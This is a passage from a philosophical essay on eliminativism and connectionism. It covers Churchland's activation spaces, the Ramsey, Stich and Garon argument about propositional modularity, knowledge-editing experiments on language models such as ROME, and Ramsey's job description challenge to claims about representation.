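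The story shows that calling beliefs functional states is not enough to save them. But the comparison with alchemy seems unfair in one respect. By Churchland's own account, the alchemists' theory followed their practice more than guided it. Folk psychology does guide predictions, including predictions about new situations. If you tell a visitor who wants the keys that they are in the cabinet, you can predict where she will go, even if nobody has kept keys there before.

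The last step also needs more support than it usually gets. People can have a badly mistaken theory about something real. Ancient astronomers wrongly thought that the stars were fixed to a turning sphere, but the stars do exist. Phlogiston turned out not to exist. To argue that beliefs are like phlogiston rather than the stars, an eliminativist has to say which of folk psychology's claims a state must satisfy to count as a belief. Stich and Ravenscroft remark that it is hard to find explicit arguments that if beliefs are absent from a mature science, they don't exist.

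### Does the view refute itself?

A popular objection is that nobody can coherently assert eliminativism. A statement means something only if it expresses a belief and an intention to communicate. If there are no beliefs or intentions, the eliminativist's own statement is meaningless, so it can't be true.

Churchland replies with a parallel he credits to Patricia Churchland. In the seventeenth century, people thought living things differed from dead ones because they contained a vital spirit. Someone might have tried to refute a sceptic by saying, "If you were right, you would have no vital spirit, so you would be dead, and your words would mean nothing." The argument fails because it assumes the theory of life that the sceptic rejects. The objection to eliminativism likewise assumes that meaning depends on belief.

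This answers the charge of incoherence but leaves Churchland with more to explain. Biologists could eventually say what living things have instead of vital spirit. An eliminativist similarly has to say what makes some noises meaningful, and what makes one theory better than another if nobody believes either. Churchland took the second problem seriously. According to McCauley's *Brainwork*, a review of Churchland's *A Neurocomputational Perspective* (1989), Churchland no longer wanted to eliminate the study of how people ought to reason and instead wanted to transform it with the help of the sciences.

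### Mines, rocks and regions of activation space

In 1981 Churchland could only imagine what might replace beliefs. He suggested that a brain state might be like a solid in four or five dimensions, and a sincerely asserted sentence like its one-dimensional shadow. He later drew a much more definite account from neural networks. In *Neurophilosophy at Work* (2007), he says that the connections between neurons embody everything a creature has ever learned, and that its concepts are regions, points or paths in the space of possible activations.

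An activation space has one dimension for each unit. The eight-sentence network has a single hidden unit, so its space is a line, with both plural nouns at 0.83 and both singular nouns at −0.83. With two hidden units the space would be a square, and with twelve it would have twelve dimensions, but distance is calculated the same way in each case. The weights determine each input's position in the space.

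Churchland's favourite example was a network that Paul Gorman and Terrence Sejnowski trained to classify sonar echoes. *Sonar, Mines vs. Rocks*, a description of their data, lists 111 echoes from a metal cylinder and 97 from a rock of roughly the same shape. Each echo consists of 60 numbers, which give the energy in different frequency bands. The network had 60 input units, a layer of hidden units, and two output units, one for each kind of object. Gorman and Sejnowski trained it by backpropagation. With twelve hidden units, it classified about 90% of new echoes correctly. Without a hidden layer, it classified only about 73% correctly.

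The hidden layer helps because it regroups the echoes. A cylinder sounds different from different angles, so two of its echoes may be less alike, band by band, than one of them and an echo from the rock. Training changes the weights until most cylinder echoes land in one region of the twelve-dimensional space and most rock echoes in another. The output units then only have to separate the two regions. Churchland thinks of the centre of each region as a prototype. An echo near the centre of the cylinder region is a typical cylinder echo, and one near the border is a doubtful case.

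*Learned Categorical Perception in Neural Nets* describes the same effect in other networks. It compares the distances between hidden activations before and after the networks learned to sort their inputs into categories. With all six ways of coding the input, learning moved the activations for members of the same category closer together and those for different categories farther apart.

No part of the sonar network resembles the sentence "That is a mine", but Clark doubts that this matters. Churchland sometimes describes the network as believing that an object is a mine, though he adds that it is too simple to really believe anything. Clark points out that we would have the same reservation about a conventional symbolic program that could only sort mines from rocks. We hesitate because the system can do so little, not because of the form of its internal states. If a creature could find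 mines, warn others about them and steer round them, Clark would say that it believed there was a mine, even if a dozen separate networks inside it shared the work.

Clark quotes Churchland's argument that folk psychology is false because neuroscience is unlikely to find anything in the brain with the structure of individual beliefs. The argument works only if folk psychology includes claims about what is inside the head. Clark denies that it does, since people who use sentences to describe protein folding do not suppose that proteins contain sentences. William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon had argued in 1990 that folk psychology does include such claims.

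In *Plato's Camera* (2012), Churchland developed the account of activation spaces into a general theory of knowledge that distinguishes three kinds of learning. In the slowest, experience adjusts the weights until the activation space becomes a map of the lasting features of some domain, such as colours or faces. The activations at any moment then mark a position on the map. Unlike a camera, which records a passing scene in an instant, the brain takes years to record what stays the same from scene to scene. In the second kind, a person applies an existing map to a new subject, as Newton did when he treated the Moon as a projectile. This can happen quickly because the weights hardly need to change. In the third kind, societies use language and institutions to pass on what individuals have learned.

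A map represents a town because distances on the paper correspond to distances between streets. Townsend (2023) calls theories of this type structural-resemblance explanations, because they explain representation by a match between relations among internal states and relations among the things represented. On such a theory, the sonar network represents something by the arrangement of all its regions, and a single point far from any other would represent nothing.

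### Can two networks share a concept?

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that this account leaves no way for different minds to think the same thing. If a concept is a position in a space, two people can share it only if their spaces have the same dimensions. But deciding whether two dimensions mean the same thing is the same problem as deciding whether two concepts do. Block (1996), in *Holism, Mental and Semantic*, explains why this is a problem for psychology. If the content of each state depends on all the others, hardly any two believers will share a state with the same content, so a generalisation about a belief will rarely cover more than one of them.

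Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, proposed ignoring the dimensions and comparing only the distances between points. (They published a longer version in 2000.) Suppose a network with two hidden units puts red at (0.1, 0.1), yellow at (0.4, 0.1) and blue at (0.1, 0.5). A second network, with three hidden units, puts red at (−0.5, 0.3, −0.5), yellow at (0.1, 0.9, −0.2) and blue at (−0.1, −0.5, 0.3). The coordinates have nothing obvious in common. The distance between two colours is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their coordinates. In the second network, the distance from red to yellow is √(0.6² + 0.6² + 0.3²), or 0.9.

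| Pair of colours | Distance in first network | Distance in second network |
|---|---|---|
| red and yellow | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| red and blue | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| yellow and blue | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Each distance in the second network is three times the corresponding distance in the first, so the correlation between the columns is 1. By this measure, the two networks represent the colours in the same way. Rotating, reflecting or uniformly enlarging either space does not change this correlation.

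Laakso and Cottrell applied the measure to networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. To imitate species with different senses, they coded the samples in four ways. The first gave the network twelve readings of the light as decimals, the second gave the same readings as 96 binary digits, and the third represented each reading as a bump of activity across five units. The fourth gave only the sample's number in a list ordered by colour. They trained five networks on each coding, all with three hidden units. Correlations were above 0.87 between networks with the same coding and above 0.8 between networks with any of the first three codings. The networks that received list numbers agreed somewhat less with the others.

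Some of this agreement may come from the inputs, because the decimal and bump codings already had a correlation of nearly 1 with each other. In a second experiment, Laakso and Cottrell varied the number of hidden units from one to ten. Networks with one or two failed to learn the task, but among the others, those with the same input coding still had an average correlation of 0.93. With the light readings as input, the correlation between hidden activations and inputs was only 0.23, so the networks had not copied a shared arrangement from their inputs. But networks trained on light readings and networks trained on list numbers now had a correlation of only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell attributed this lower correlation to shorter training. Their results are good evidence that networks of different sizes can arrange colours alike, but much weaker evidence that networks with different input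 codings can.

Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, replied that this does not address their objection, which was about dimensions of meaning, such as hard to soft or heavy to light. The dimensions in the experiments are hidden units. They imagine two people who place rocks identically on the three dimensions they share. One of them also has a fourth dimension, for how animate things are, and thinks rocks are livelier than turtles. It would be strange to call their concepts of a rock alike because three dimensions out of four agree. Fodor and Lepore also doubt that similarity of content would be of much use to psychology, since a person who wants a diamond will not settle for an imitation, even though the two are very similar.

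Their distinction between units and meanings is correct, but Churchland can deny that his theory needs dimensions of meaning. If content depends on how points lie relative to each other, no single axis has to stand for anything. The rocks example is also weaker against this version, because a person who thinks rocks are livelier than turtles will place rocks closer to animals, and comparing distances would reveal the difference. Churchland still has to show that sharing a geometry amounts to sharing content.

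The experiments don't show this, because Laakso and Cottrell matched the points in advance. They knew which activations to compare because the same colour sample had caused both. Churchland concedes this, but claims that the geometry alone is enough to match the points. That is true in the table, because the three distances in each network are all different and only one pairing makes them correspond. But if the colours formed an equilateral triangle in each network, any pairing would fit.

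A worse problem is that matching by shape alone can pair representations of unrelated things. Suppose that one network arranges twelve evenly spaced hues in a ring, and another does the same with the hours on a clock face. The distances could match perfectly, but the networks would not share a concept of red. The natural remedy is to appeal to causes again, so that a point stands for red partly because red things produce it. But Fodor and Lepore had asked why, if causal relations give some representations their content, they should not do so for all of them. If they do, the geometry might explain how a network generalises from one colour to another, but not what any of its states are about.

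### Do separately trained models converge?

It would be striking if networks regularly arrived at a shared geometry on their own, whether or not that amounted to shared content. Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued in 2024 that large models are converging in this way, even when some learn from images and others from text, and called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. They compared which items each model places closest together. More capable language models agreed better with vision models, but the highest score was only about 0.16 out of 1, meaning that on average about a sixth of an item's nearest neighbours in one model were also among its nearest neighbours in the other. This supports a trend towards agreement, but most of the fine structure still differed.

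High scores can also mislead. Comparisons of this kind between networks and primate brains have produced contradictory findings, which Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues traced to mistaken inferences about mechanism. For example, if every large object in a set of test images is also red, a network that detects size and a network that detects colour may arrange the images almost identically. The difference would show only with a small red object or a large green one. Laakso and Cottrell's correlation has the same weakness, since it compares the networks only on the samples someone chose to test.

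Brown and Farivar argue in *The topology of representational geometry* that comparing pairs of distances also misses the overall shape of a space. If we cut a small gap in a ring of hues, most distances hardly change and the correlation stays high. But the ring no longer closes, and a network that moves along it from hue to hue can't get from purple back to red. Churchland calls some concepts paths through activation space, so for him networks with and without the gap would differ in what they represent.

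### Believing and representing

If Churchland is right that there are no beliefs, then neither the sonar network nor a human sonar operator believes that the echo came from a mine. His eliminativism therefore does not support the claim that people have beliefs while networks merely process numbers. If Clark is right instead, the network lacks beliefs because it can do so little, and a network with a wide enough range of abilities could have them.

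Churchland's arguments against folk psychology don't count against the claim that the network represents a mine. Clark describes two ways of assigning content that Paul and Patricia Churchland had distinguished. Translational content comes from mapping a whole system of internal states onto the sentences of a language. Calibrational content requires only that a state reliably indicate some feature, as a certain height of the alcohol in a thermometer indicates 0°C. If brains contain nothing like sentences, most of their states will have calibrational content. The sonar network's states can have it too, and they can be wrong, as when an echo from the rock produces a state in the region for cylinders.

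Saying that the network represents *that this is a mine* is a stronger claim, because it gives a region of activation space the content of a sentence. Even saying that it represents a mine may be too strong. The "mine" echoes given to Gorman and Sejnowski's network all came from a metal cylinder, and we can't tell from calibration alone whether the region stands for mines, metal cylinders, or whatever produces such echoes.

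## Whether a network's stored facts are separate states

Clark holds that people who talk about beliefs make no claims about what is inside the head. The best-known argument for the opposite view comes from Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*. They argue that people ordinarily treat beliefs as separate inner states, and that some neural networks store facts without any such states. They conclude that if human memory works like those networks, there are no beliefs. Churchland complained that folk psychology explains too little, whereas Ramsey and colleagues challenge only its assumption that beliefs are separate states.

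Propositional modularity is the assumption that beliefs and other propositional attitudes have contents, help to cause behaviour and further attitudes, and are functionally discrete. A stored belief is functionally discrete if a person can gain it, lose it or act on it separately from other beliefs.

Suppose Henry wakes from a nap and has forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, but nothing else. The story makes perfect sense, so folk psychology seems to allow people to lose beliefs one at a time. (More or less: Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, points out that someone who forgets he has unplugged the phone also stops believing that callers can't reach him.)

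Their other main example is Inspector Clouseau. The butler claims to have spent the evening at the village hotel and come back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, and he infers that the butler is lying, though either belief alone would have been enough. According to folk psychology, there is a fact about whether he used the belief about the hotel, the one about the train, or both. For that to be true, the beliefs must be stored separately, and one must also be able to stay inactive while he reasons from the other. Ramsey and colleagues therefore ask which of a network's stored facts was active in a given judgement.

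### Networks A and B

Ramsey and colleagues' Network A classifies sixteen propositions as true or false. Ten are true, such as *Dogs have fur*, and six are false, such as *Fish have legs*. The network has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, connected by 68 weights. Each hidden and output unit also has a bias, a number added to its summed input. Eight input units encode the animal and eight encode what it has. For example, *Dogs* switches on units 1, 2, 7 and 8, and *have fur* switches on units 13 to 16. They trained the network by backpropagation until its output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. It also correctly classified two new propositions, *Cats have legs* as true and *Cats have scales* as false.

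In older models of memory, each proposition has its own node with labelled links to the concepts in it. One can delete a node without changing the others, or check whether a search through memory activated it. Network A has no such nodes. Unit 1 is on for all three animals, so its weights contribute to every judgement the network makes. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the stored fact that dogs have fur played a part when the network judged that cats have fur.

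They then trained Network B the same way on those sixteen propositions plus one more, *Fish have eggs*. Its weights differ from Network A's in many places, and no particular difference corresponds to the added fact.

This comparison is weaker than it looks, because two networks trained on the same sixteen propositions from different random weights would also differ in many places. The differences need not come from the seventeenth proposition. The paper's codes also make it possible to add the seventeenth proposition separately. *Have eggs* switches on units 9 and 10, which none of the other propositions use. Someone could therefore adjust only the eight weights from those units until *Fish have eggs* produced the same hidden activations as *Fish have gills*. Network A would then accept the new proposition, and its other sixteen answers would not change. It would reject *Cats have eggs*,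 because it would treat eggs as it treats gills, and it has learned that cats don't have gills. This method doesn't work for the original sixteen propositions, because none of them has an input unit to itself.

Ramsey and colleagues also use the two networks to make a point about psychology as a science. Psychologists generalise about people who believe that dogs have fur, but countless different networks could store that fact, and their weights and units may have nothing in common.

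The whole argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Folk psychology is committed to propositional modularity.
2. In networks like A and B, no separate part stores any particular fact, so no stored fact can be active while the others are idle.
3. If human memory is such a network, nothing in people is much like a belief as folk psychology describes it.
4. When nothing in a better theory is much like what the old theory described, we should conclude that the old theory's entities don't exist, as chemists did with phlogiston.

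The argument applies only to networks that spread each fact over many weights and whose hidden units don't stand for anything in particular. The network must also be offered as a theory of memory itself, not of the hardware that memory runs on. Ramsey and colleagues don't claim that human memory works like this. Someone certain that people have beliefs could use the same argument to conclude that human memory doesn't work this way, and Ramsey and colleagues expected that conclusion to please Fodor and Pylyshyn.

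### Looking for the beliefs

Gary Cottrell, Adrian Cussins and others suggested that the beliefs are patterns of activation. Each proposition Network A receives, such as *Dogs have fur*, produces its own combination of values in the four hidden units. Ramsey and colleagues reply that beliefs last longer than these patterns. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, even if you haven't thought about it today, but a network has only one pattern of activation at a time. Ned Block and Frank Jackson suggested that a lasting belief might instead be the disposition to produce the pattern. But all of Network A's dispositions depend on the same weights, and Ramsey and colleagues see no way for one to have an effect while another has none.

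Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, dispute this last step. They argue that units and connections can be active without every representation stored in them being active, and they built a network as an example. According to Egan, one can add or delete a single representation in this network, even though it stores each one in a distributed way.

Simple arithmetic shows how two items stored across the same memory cells can still be separate. Two cells can store the numbers 3 and 5 as their sum, 8, and their difference, −2. Each cell helps store both numbers, but half the sum of the cells is 3 and half their difference is 5. Adding 1 to each cell changes the 3 to a 4 and leaves the 5 unchanged, because the cells now hold 9 and −1, and half their difference is still 5. A process that only adds the cells depends on the first number and not on the second,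 so one stored number can be active while the other is idle.

Egan objects to premise 2 on the general ground that a fact may have effects of its own even if no separate part stores it. This seems right, but it doesn't show that the facts in Network A are functionally discrete, since that depends on the network's particular weights.

Clark's *Beyond Eliminativism* (1989) had already answered the point about generalisations by arguing that a higher-level description can legitimately group physically quite different mechanisms, as long as the grouping is interesting and useful. People who believe that dogs have fur will all expect a new puppy to be furry, whatever their synapses are like. But grouping people by belief doesn't show which of his beliefs Clouseau used.

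Clark later proposed testing whether a belief caused an action by asking whether the agent would have acted without it. If you see a car crash and dial 999, you would not have dialled without the belief that there had been a crash, but you would have dialled without the belief that cats have fur. Stich, in *Do True Believers Exist?* (1991), answers that the test fails for Clouseau. Suppose Clouseau reached his conclusion using only the belief about the train. Without that belief, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. Clark's test would then wrongly imply that the belief about the train was not the cause. Such cases are common, because people often have more than one good reason for what they conclude.

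### What ordinary talk commits people to

Other critics reject premise 1, or at least the reading of it that the argument needs. Egan grants that folk psychology treats beliefs as functionally discrete causes, but denies that it includes any claim about how the brain realises them. Bogdan, in *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology*, puts the objection as a dilemma. If propositional modularity only requires that some mechanism produce discrete beliefs, no discovery about networks is likely to refute it. If it requires the mechanism itself to have a separate part for each belief, ordinary people aren't committed to it.

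The dilemma is a good one, but the weaker requirement may not be as empty as Bogdan thinks. The ordinary claim that Clouseau used one belief and not the other would be wrong if nothing in his brain, however complicated, made it true.

In *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, a review of Clark's later work, Stich (1994) complains that philosophers, himself included, had tried to settle by reflection alone what ordinary people think beliefs are. Clark had proposed that a believer must be able to recognise some of its own past mistakes. Stich doubts that his cat can do this, but reports that his family would vigorously insist that the cat has beliefs. He thinks only experiments could settle what ordinary people are committed to.

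Stich had by then also given up premise 4. If a word like "belief" refers only to things that fit nearly everything a theory claims about them, very little that people now talk about exists. If it refers to whatever people were trying to describe, however inaccurately, phlogiston may exist, because the word may have referred to oxygen. Stich came to suspect that no theory of reference is correct for such cases, and that "there are no beliefs" is neither true nor false.

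Critics had compared Network A with a word processor, which may scatter a sentence across a computer's memory but can still delete that sentence alone. Ramsey and colleagues admitted that they could not rule out a hidden encoding of this kind in the network, and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument that its facts are not stored as separate states. They thought their critics had to show that such an encoding was likely. Researchers can now look for one in language models, which store far more facts than Network A.

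### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

Each layer of a transformer contains a block of units called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) credits Geva and colleagues with being among the first to propose that these blocks work like a key-value memory. An incoming pattern of activation (the key) triggers an outgoing pattern (the value), which changes the model's prediction of the next word. Other researchers then proposed that the blocks store facts this way, for example the fact that Ottawa is the capital of Canada.

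Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for such facts by a method called causal tracing. It has three steps:

- Run the model on a prompt such as *The Eiffel Tower is in the city of*, and save all the activations.
- Run it again with random noise added to the words *Eiffel Tower*, so that it no longer predicts *Paris*.
- Repeat the noisy run many times, each time restoring a few of the saved activations, and measure how far the probability of *Paris* recovers.

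The activations that did most to bring the answer back came from MLPs in the middle layers, at the last word of the subject.

Their editing method, ROME, then rewrites the weights of one such block. The key is the block's incoming activation for *Eiffel Tower*, and the new value is a pattern that makes the model predict *Rome*. In its simplest form, an edit of this type changes the weights into each output of the block by

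$$\text{change} = \frac{(\text{desired} - \text{current}) \times \text{key}}{\text{squared length of the key}}$$

This is the delta rule again, with a learning rate just large enough to remove the whole error in one step.

The two memory cells show when such an edit stays separate. Half the sum of the cells is what the key (0.5, 0.5) retrieves, and its squared length is 0.5. Changing 3 to 4 therefore adds (4 − 3) × (0.5, 0.5) / 0.5, or 1, to each cell. The second number has the key (0.5, −0.5), which is at right angles to the first, so it doesn't change. But the key (1, 0), which retrieves the contents of the first cell, is not at right angles to the first key, and what it retrieves goes from 8 to 9. Two cells can hold only two numbers independently. A network that stores more facts than it has room for at right angles must let some of them overlap, and an edit to one will disturb others.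 (ROME's full formula uses statistics from ordinary text to limit this.)

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 invented facts in GPT-2 XL and 2,000 in the larger GPT-J. Ordinary retraining of GPT-J inserted the new fact every time, but made nearly 90% of its answers about neighbouring subjects wrong. ROME's edits still worked when the prompts were reworded, and mostly left answers about neighbouring subjects unchanged. The edits worked best at the last word of the subject and in the middle layers, the locations that the tracing had identified. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that they understood both where a model stores facts and how.

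### Location and editing come apart

The agreement between tracing and editing didn't hold up. Hase and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, pointed out that a successful edit at the traced location doesn't show that it was necessary, or even the best choice. They found that the layer where tracing located a fact was a poor guide to the layer where editing worked best. *Localized Definitions and Distributed Reasoning* (2025) summarizes their result as no correlation.

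The traced location also changes with the wording of the prompt. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing placed the fact of where the Eiffel Tower is at layer 16 for *The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of*, at layer 12 for *You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of*, and at layer 20 for *The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in*. The results still tended to fall in the same region of the model, so facts may have a rough location.

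Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, made the problem sharper, though they studied a general tendency to answer truthfully rather than single facts. Their model has 1,024 attention heads, the components that move information between words. Earlier researchers had used probes to pick 16 heads and made the model more truthful by adding a fixed pattern to those heads' activations. Wang and Veitch searched for the best possible edit to the chosen heads and to 16 random heads, and found that the random heads often worked just as well. This weakens the evidence that the chosen heads are special, which was that the earlier kind of edit often did nothing noticeable at random heads. They then edited 24 heads one at a time, and five of these edits each matched the effect of retraining across the whole model.

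These results are evidence against the idea that a fact is stored in one place, but not against functional discreteness. The number 3 had no cell of its own, and we could still change only that number. Ramsey and colleagues would be right to say that no single part of the model stores the fact about the Eiffel Tower, but they would still need to show that nobody can change that fact without changing others.

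There is also some evidence that a network's stored facts are not fully separate. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) found that earlier editing methods based on causal tracing generally disturbed similar but unrelated facts. *Moir* (2026) traced facts in six models and describes the storage as highly localised, but adds that the weights involved "do not store facts in isolation".

### In Rome, but still in France

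If the Eiffel Tower were in Rome, it would also be in Italy, and the local language would be Italian. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) calls such consequences ripple effects. It introduces RippleEdits, a test of whether an edited model's answers reflect these consequences while unrelated facts about the same subject stay unchanged. The leading editing methods often failed the test, and simply putting the new fact in the prompt did best.

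The gap is still there. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) ran several methods on the same RippleEdits questions with the model Qwen2.5-7B:

| Method | Where the new fact goes | Score (out of 1) |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | weights | 0.15 |
| AlphaEdit | weights | 0.17 |
| WISE | added side memory | 0.14 |
| Retrieval | prompt | 0.44 |

Even with retrieval, which gives the best score, the model gets more than half the test wrong. Retrieval puts the new fact in the prompt as its own sentence, fully separate from other facts. So some of the failure probably comes from how this fairly small model reasons with a fact rather than how it stores one.

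Part of the trouble may be that editors insert bare facts. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) found that training on isolated statements worked clearly worse than training on stories that put the new facts in context, especially when a question required the model to use the new knowledge elsewhere. But richer training can spread a fact too widely. *Believe It or Not* (2025) trained models on synthetic news articles, textbooks and papers that supported an invented fact. Without precautions such as a tag at the start of each document, the models tended to mention the fact when answering unrelated questions.

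How far an edit spreads seems to depend as much on the weights as on the logical relations between facts. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) relates the spread to gradient similarity, which is high when the weight changes that would strengthen one fact would also strengthen the other. This is another form of the overlap between keys. Two unrelated facts can overlap in the weights, and a fact need not overlap with the facts that follow from it.

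### What an edit can show

Suppose an edit made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome however the question was phrased, draw the right consequences, and change no other answer. This would show that the network could gain a fact separately, which Ramsey and colleagues had seen no serious reason to expect of networks like theirs. It would not show that the network had stored the old fact separately, because the edit might override that fact without removing it. This is a serious possibility because Wang and Veitch's edit to random heads changed the model's behaviour without any sign that those heads had been responsible for it before. Deleting a fact would be a better test, because it is closer to what happened to Henry.

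An edit can fail by changing too much or too little. If editing a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome also changes where it places the Louvre, the facts are entangled, as Ramsey and colleagues would expect. One method's failure is weak evidence, since a better method might find the right combination of weights, like adding 1 to both cells. The evidence would become strong only if every method failed. If the model instead places the tower in Rome but also still in France, the new fact is too separate from the others. Folk psychology allows some of this separation. Henry can believe that the keys are in the refrigerator and go on searching the bedroom. But a state that hardly ever affected any other conclusion would lack the causal role that propositional modularity requires, even though it would be functionally discrete.

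Neither kind of result answers the question about Clouseau. Suppose a language model has learned both that the hotel is closed and that the train is out of service, and infers that the butler is lying. If we delete the fact about the train, the model may reach the same conclusion from the fact about the hotel, which was Stich's objection to Clark's test. In a network, though, an experimenter can prevent this by deleting the fact about the train while holding the activations that carry the fact about the hotel at their values from the original run. If the conclusion disappears, the model had relied on the fact about the train, and if it survives, the model was already using the fact about the hotel. The experiment requires activations that carry one fact and not the other. If nobody could find any, even as a complicated combination of units, we would have no good reason to think that the model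 had used one fact rather than the other.

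## What a state must do to count as a representation

If researchers found activations that carried only the fact about the train, they would still have to show that those activations represent it. A tree's rings carry information about its age, but they don't represent it to the tree. William Ramsey had argued alongside Stich and Garon that some networks contain no beliefs. In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), he extended his doubts to representations, concluding that much of what neuroscientists and network researchers call representation isn't representation.

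*Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge* (Ward 2026) explains that Ramsey separates what gives a representation its particular content from what makes a state function as a representation at all. The job description challenge is to explain the second, and in particular how having content is relevant to what the state does. Someone could describe a door stop as representing the message "stop moving here", but this adds nothing to the fact that it blocks the door.

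Sprevak (2011), in *Review of Representation Reconsidered*, finds three conditions in Ramsey's challenge. A mental representation must be capable of having content that doesn't come from an outside interpreter. It must interact causally with other states, and its content must matter to how the system works, or at least to the best explanation of how it works. Most of Ramsey's argument depends on the third condition.

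### Ramsey's four cases

Ramsey accepts the inputs and outputs of sub-computations as representations. Suppose a machine multiplies 4 by 3 using a component that adds. The component adds 4 and 4 to get 8, then adds 8 and 4 to get 12. Physically it receives and emits only voltages, but we have to treat those voltages as numbers to explain how it helps the machine multiply.

He also counts internal models as representations. Someone who wants to know whether a sofa will go through a door can slide a paper sofa across a floor plan. This works only because the paper and the plan stand in for the sofa and the room. If a brain or a computer solves problems by operating on a model inside it, we can't explain its success without treating the parts of the model as stand-ins for things outside.

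Ramsey denies that receptors, which are states that something in the environment reliably triggers, are representations. Neuroscientists often say that a cell in the visual cortex represents an edge because it fires when an edge is present. But the immune system responds just as reliably to infections, and nobody thinks it represents them. If reliable triggering were enough, Ramsey says, the claim that thinking involves representations would be the "remarkably boring thesis" that thinking involves states triggered by specific conditions. He prefers to call receptors causal mediators or relay switches.

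Ramsey's last case is tacit representation, which includes the dispositions stored in a network's weights. Grush (2008), in a review also called *Representation Reconsidered*, describes it as the reverse of the receptor case, in which certain things reliably cause the state. A tacit representation is a state that reliably causes certain things. Ramsey objects that dispositions are everywhere. Salt is disposed to dissolve in water without representing anything about water. We seem to lose nothing if we replace "the weights represent the agreement rule" with "the weights dispose the network to choose the agreeing verb".

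This verdict matters most for trained networks because their activations last only while they process an input, so whatever a network has learned must be in its weights. If Ramsey is right, an idle network represents nothing, and saying that it stores the capital of Canada means only that it is disposed to answer "Ottawa". Evans's account of tacit knowledge would still hold, since it requires only dispositions with the right structure. Churchland's claim that a trained network contains a map of its subject would need rewording, because the weights don't resemble the subject, though the activations they produce may.

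But weights that represent nothing could still produce activations that form a model. Ramsey found internal models mainly in symbolic programs, so he thought psychology was moving away from representation as networks replaced those programs. Grush objects that the kind of representation a system uses is a separate matter from the kind of system it is. He gives the example of the emulator, a component that predicts the results of a movement. Emulators are internal models by Ramsey's own standard, though theories based on them differ greatly from symbolic programs. Sprevak adds that a receptor can be part of a model. When the brain uses the activity of edge cells to work out what is in front of it, that activity stands in for edges. These objections seem right. They leave the job description challenge intact, but if they hold, whether a particular network has representations depends on what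 it does with its states.

Ward applies the challenge to states that direct behaviour. The firing of a motor neuron makes a muscle contract, but Ward counts it as a trigger, not a command. A directive state represents an outcome only if it can help bring that outcome about through different behaviours. By this standard, the hidden unit in the eight-sentence network does not represent the command *produce "are"*, because it can affect the outputs in only one way.

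### Watt's governor

The philosopher Timothy van Gelder argued that a system can control something skilfully without representing it. His example was James Watt's eighteenth-century governor, which keeps a steam engine at a constant speed. The engine's flywheel turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each with a metal ball at the end. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and upwards, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When the engine slows, the arms drop and the valve opens.

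At a steady speed, the angle θ between the arms and the vertical satisfies

$$\cos\theta = \frac{g}{l\,\Omega^2}$$

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, *l* is the length of the arms and Ω is the spindle's speed in radians per second. Arms half a metre long settle at about 44° when the spindle makes 50 turns a minute, and at about 60° when it makes 60. It is tempting to say that the angle represents the speed.

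Van Gelder compared this device with an imaginary computational governor, which would measure the speed, compare it with the desired speed, calculate a correction, adjust the valve and start again. Its components would pass one another values for speed and pressure, which Ramsey would accept as representations. Van Gelder gave four reasons for denying that Watt's governor contains any:

- Engineers explain how it works without mentioning representations.
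- A correlation between angle and speed would not be enough for representation.
- There is no reliable correlation anyway. If the load drops and the spindle jumps from 50 to 60 turns a minute, the arms are still near 44° for a moment.
- The angle and the speed continuously determine each other, and "representation" is too simple a notion for this relationship.

Wheeler (1993), in *Explaining the Behaviour of Springs, Pendulums, and Cognizers*, sympathises with van Gelder and stresses that the periods without a correlation matter most, since a governor is useful because loads and pressures change.

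Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, answers all four arguments. Engineers explain the governor by saying that the arms register the speed, even if they may not use the word "representation". The flywheel's speed can't move a valve directly, so Watt added the arms to put the speed into a form that the valve mechanism could use. Representation therefore depends on this use, not on correlation alone. The lag is a brief misrepresentation, which any theory of representation has to allow. And a state can stand in for something that it helps to change.

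Bechtel is right that a state can represent something it also influences. A driver who watches the speedometer while braking represents a speed that she is changing. His claim that we need the notion of a stand-in to understand the governor is less convincing. "A faster engine raises the arms, and rising arms close the valve" explains how the device works in purely causal terms. Ramsey gives the example of a gun's firing pin, which passes the effect of the trigger on to the cartridge. Its designers included it for that purpose, but it doesn't represent the trigger. The governor's arms seem to do much the same, passing the effect of the engine's speed on to the valve.

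Whether the governor's arms represent the engine's speed depends partly on what one requires of a representation, and Bechtel requires less than Ramsey. But even by Bechtel's conditions, the arms have their function because of what Watt intended, so the governor can't show how a state could have content without a designer or interpreter to give it.

### Dretske and the word *lens*

On Fred Dretske's strict definition, a state carries the information that something is so if, given that state and normal background conditions, the probability that it is so is 1. If a state could represent only the information it carried, it could never be wrong. Dretske therefore adds that, to represent something, a state must have the function of carrying information about it. It gets this function when a system comes to use it because of the information it carries.

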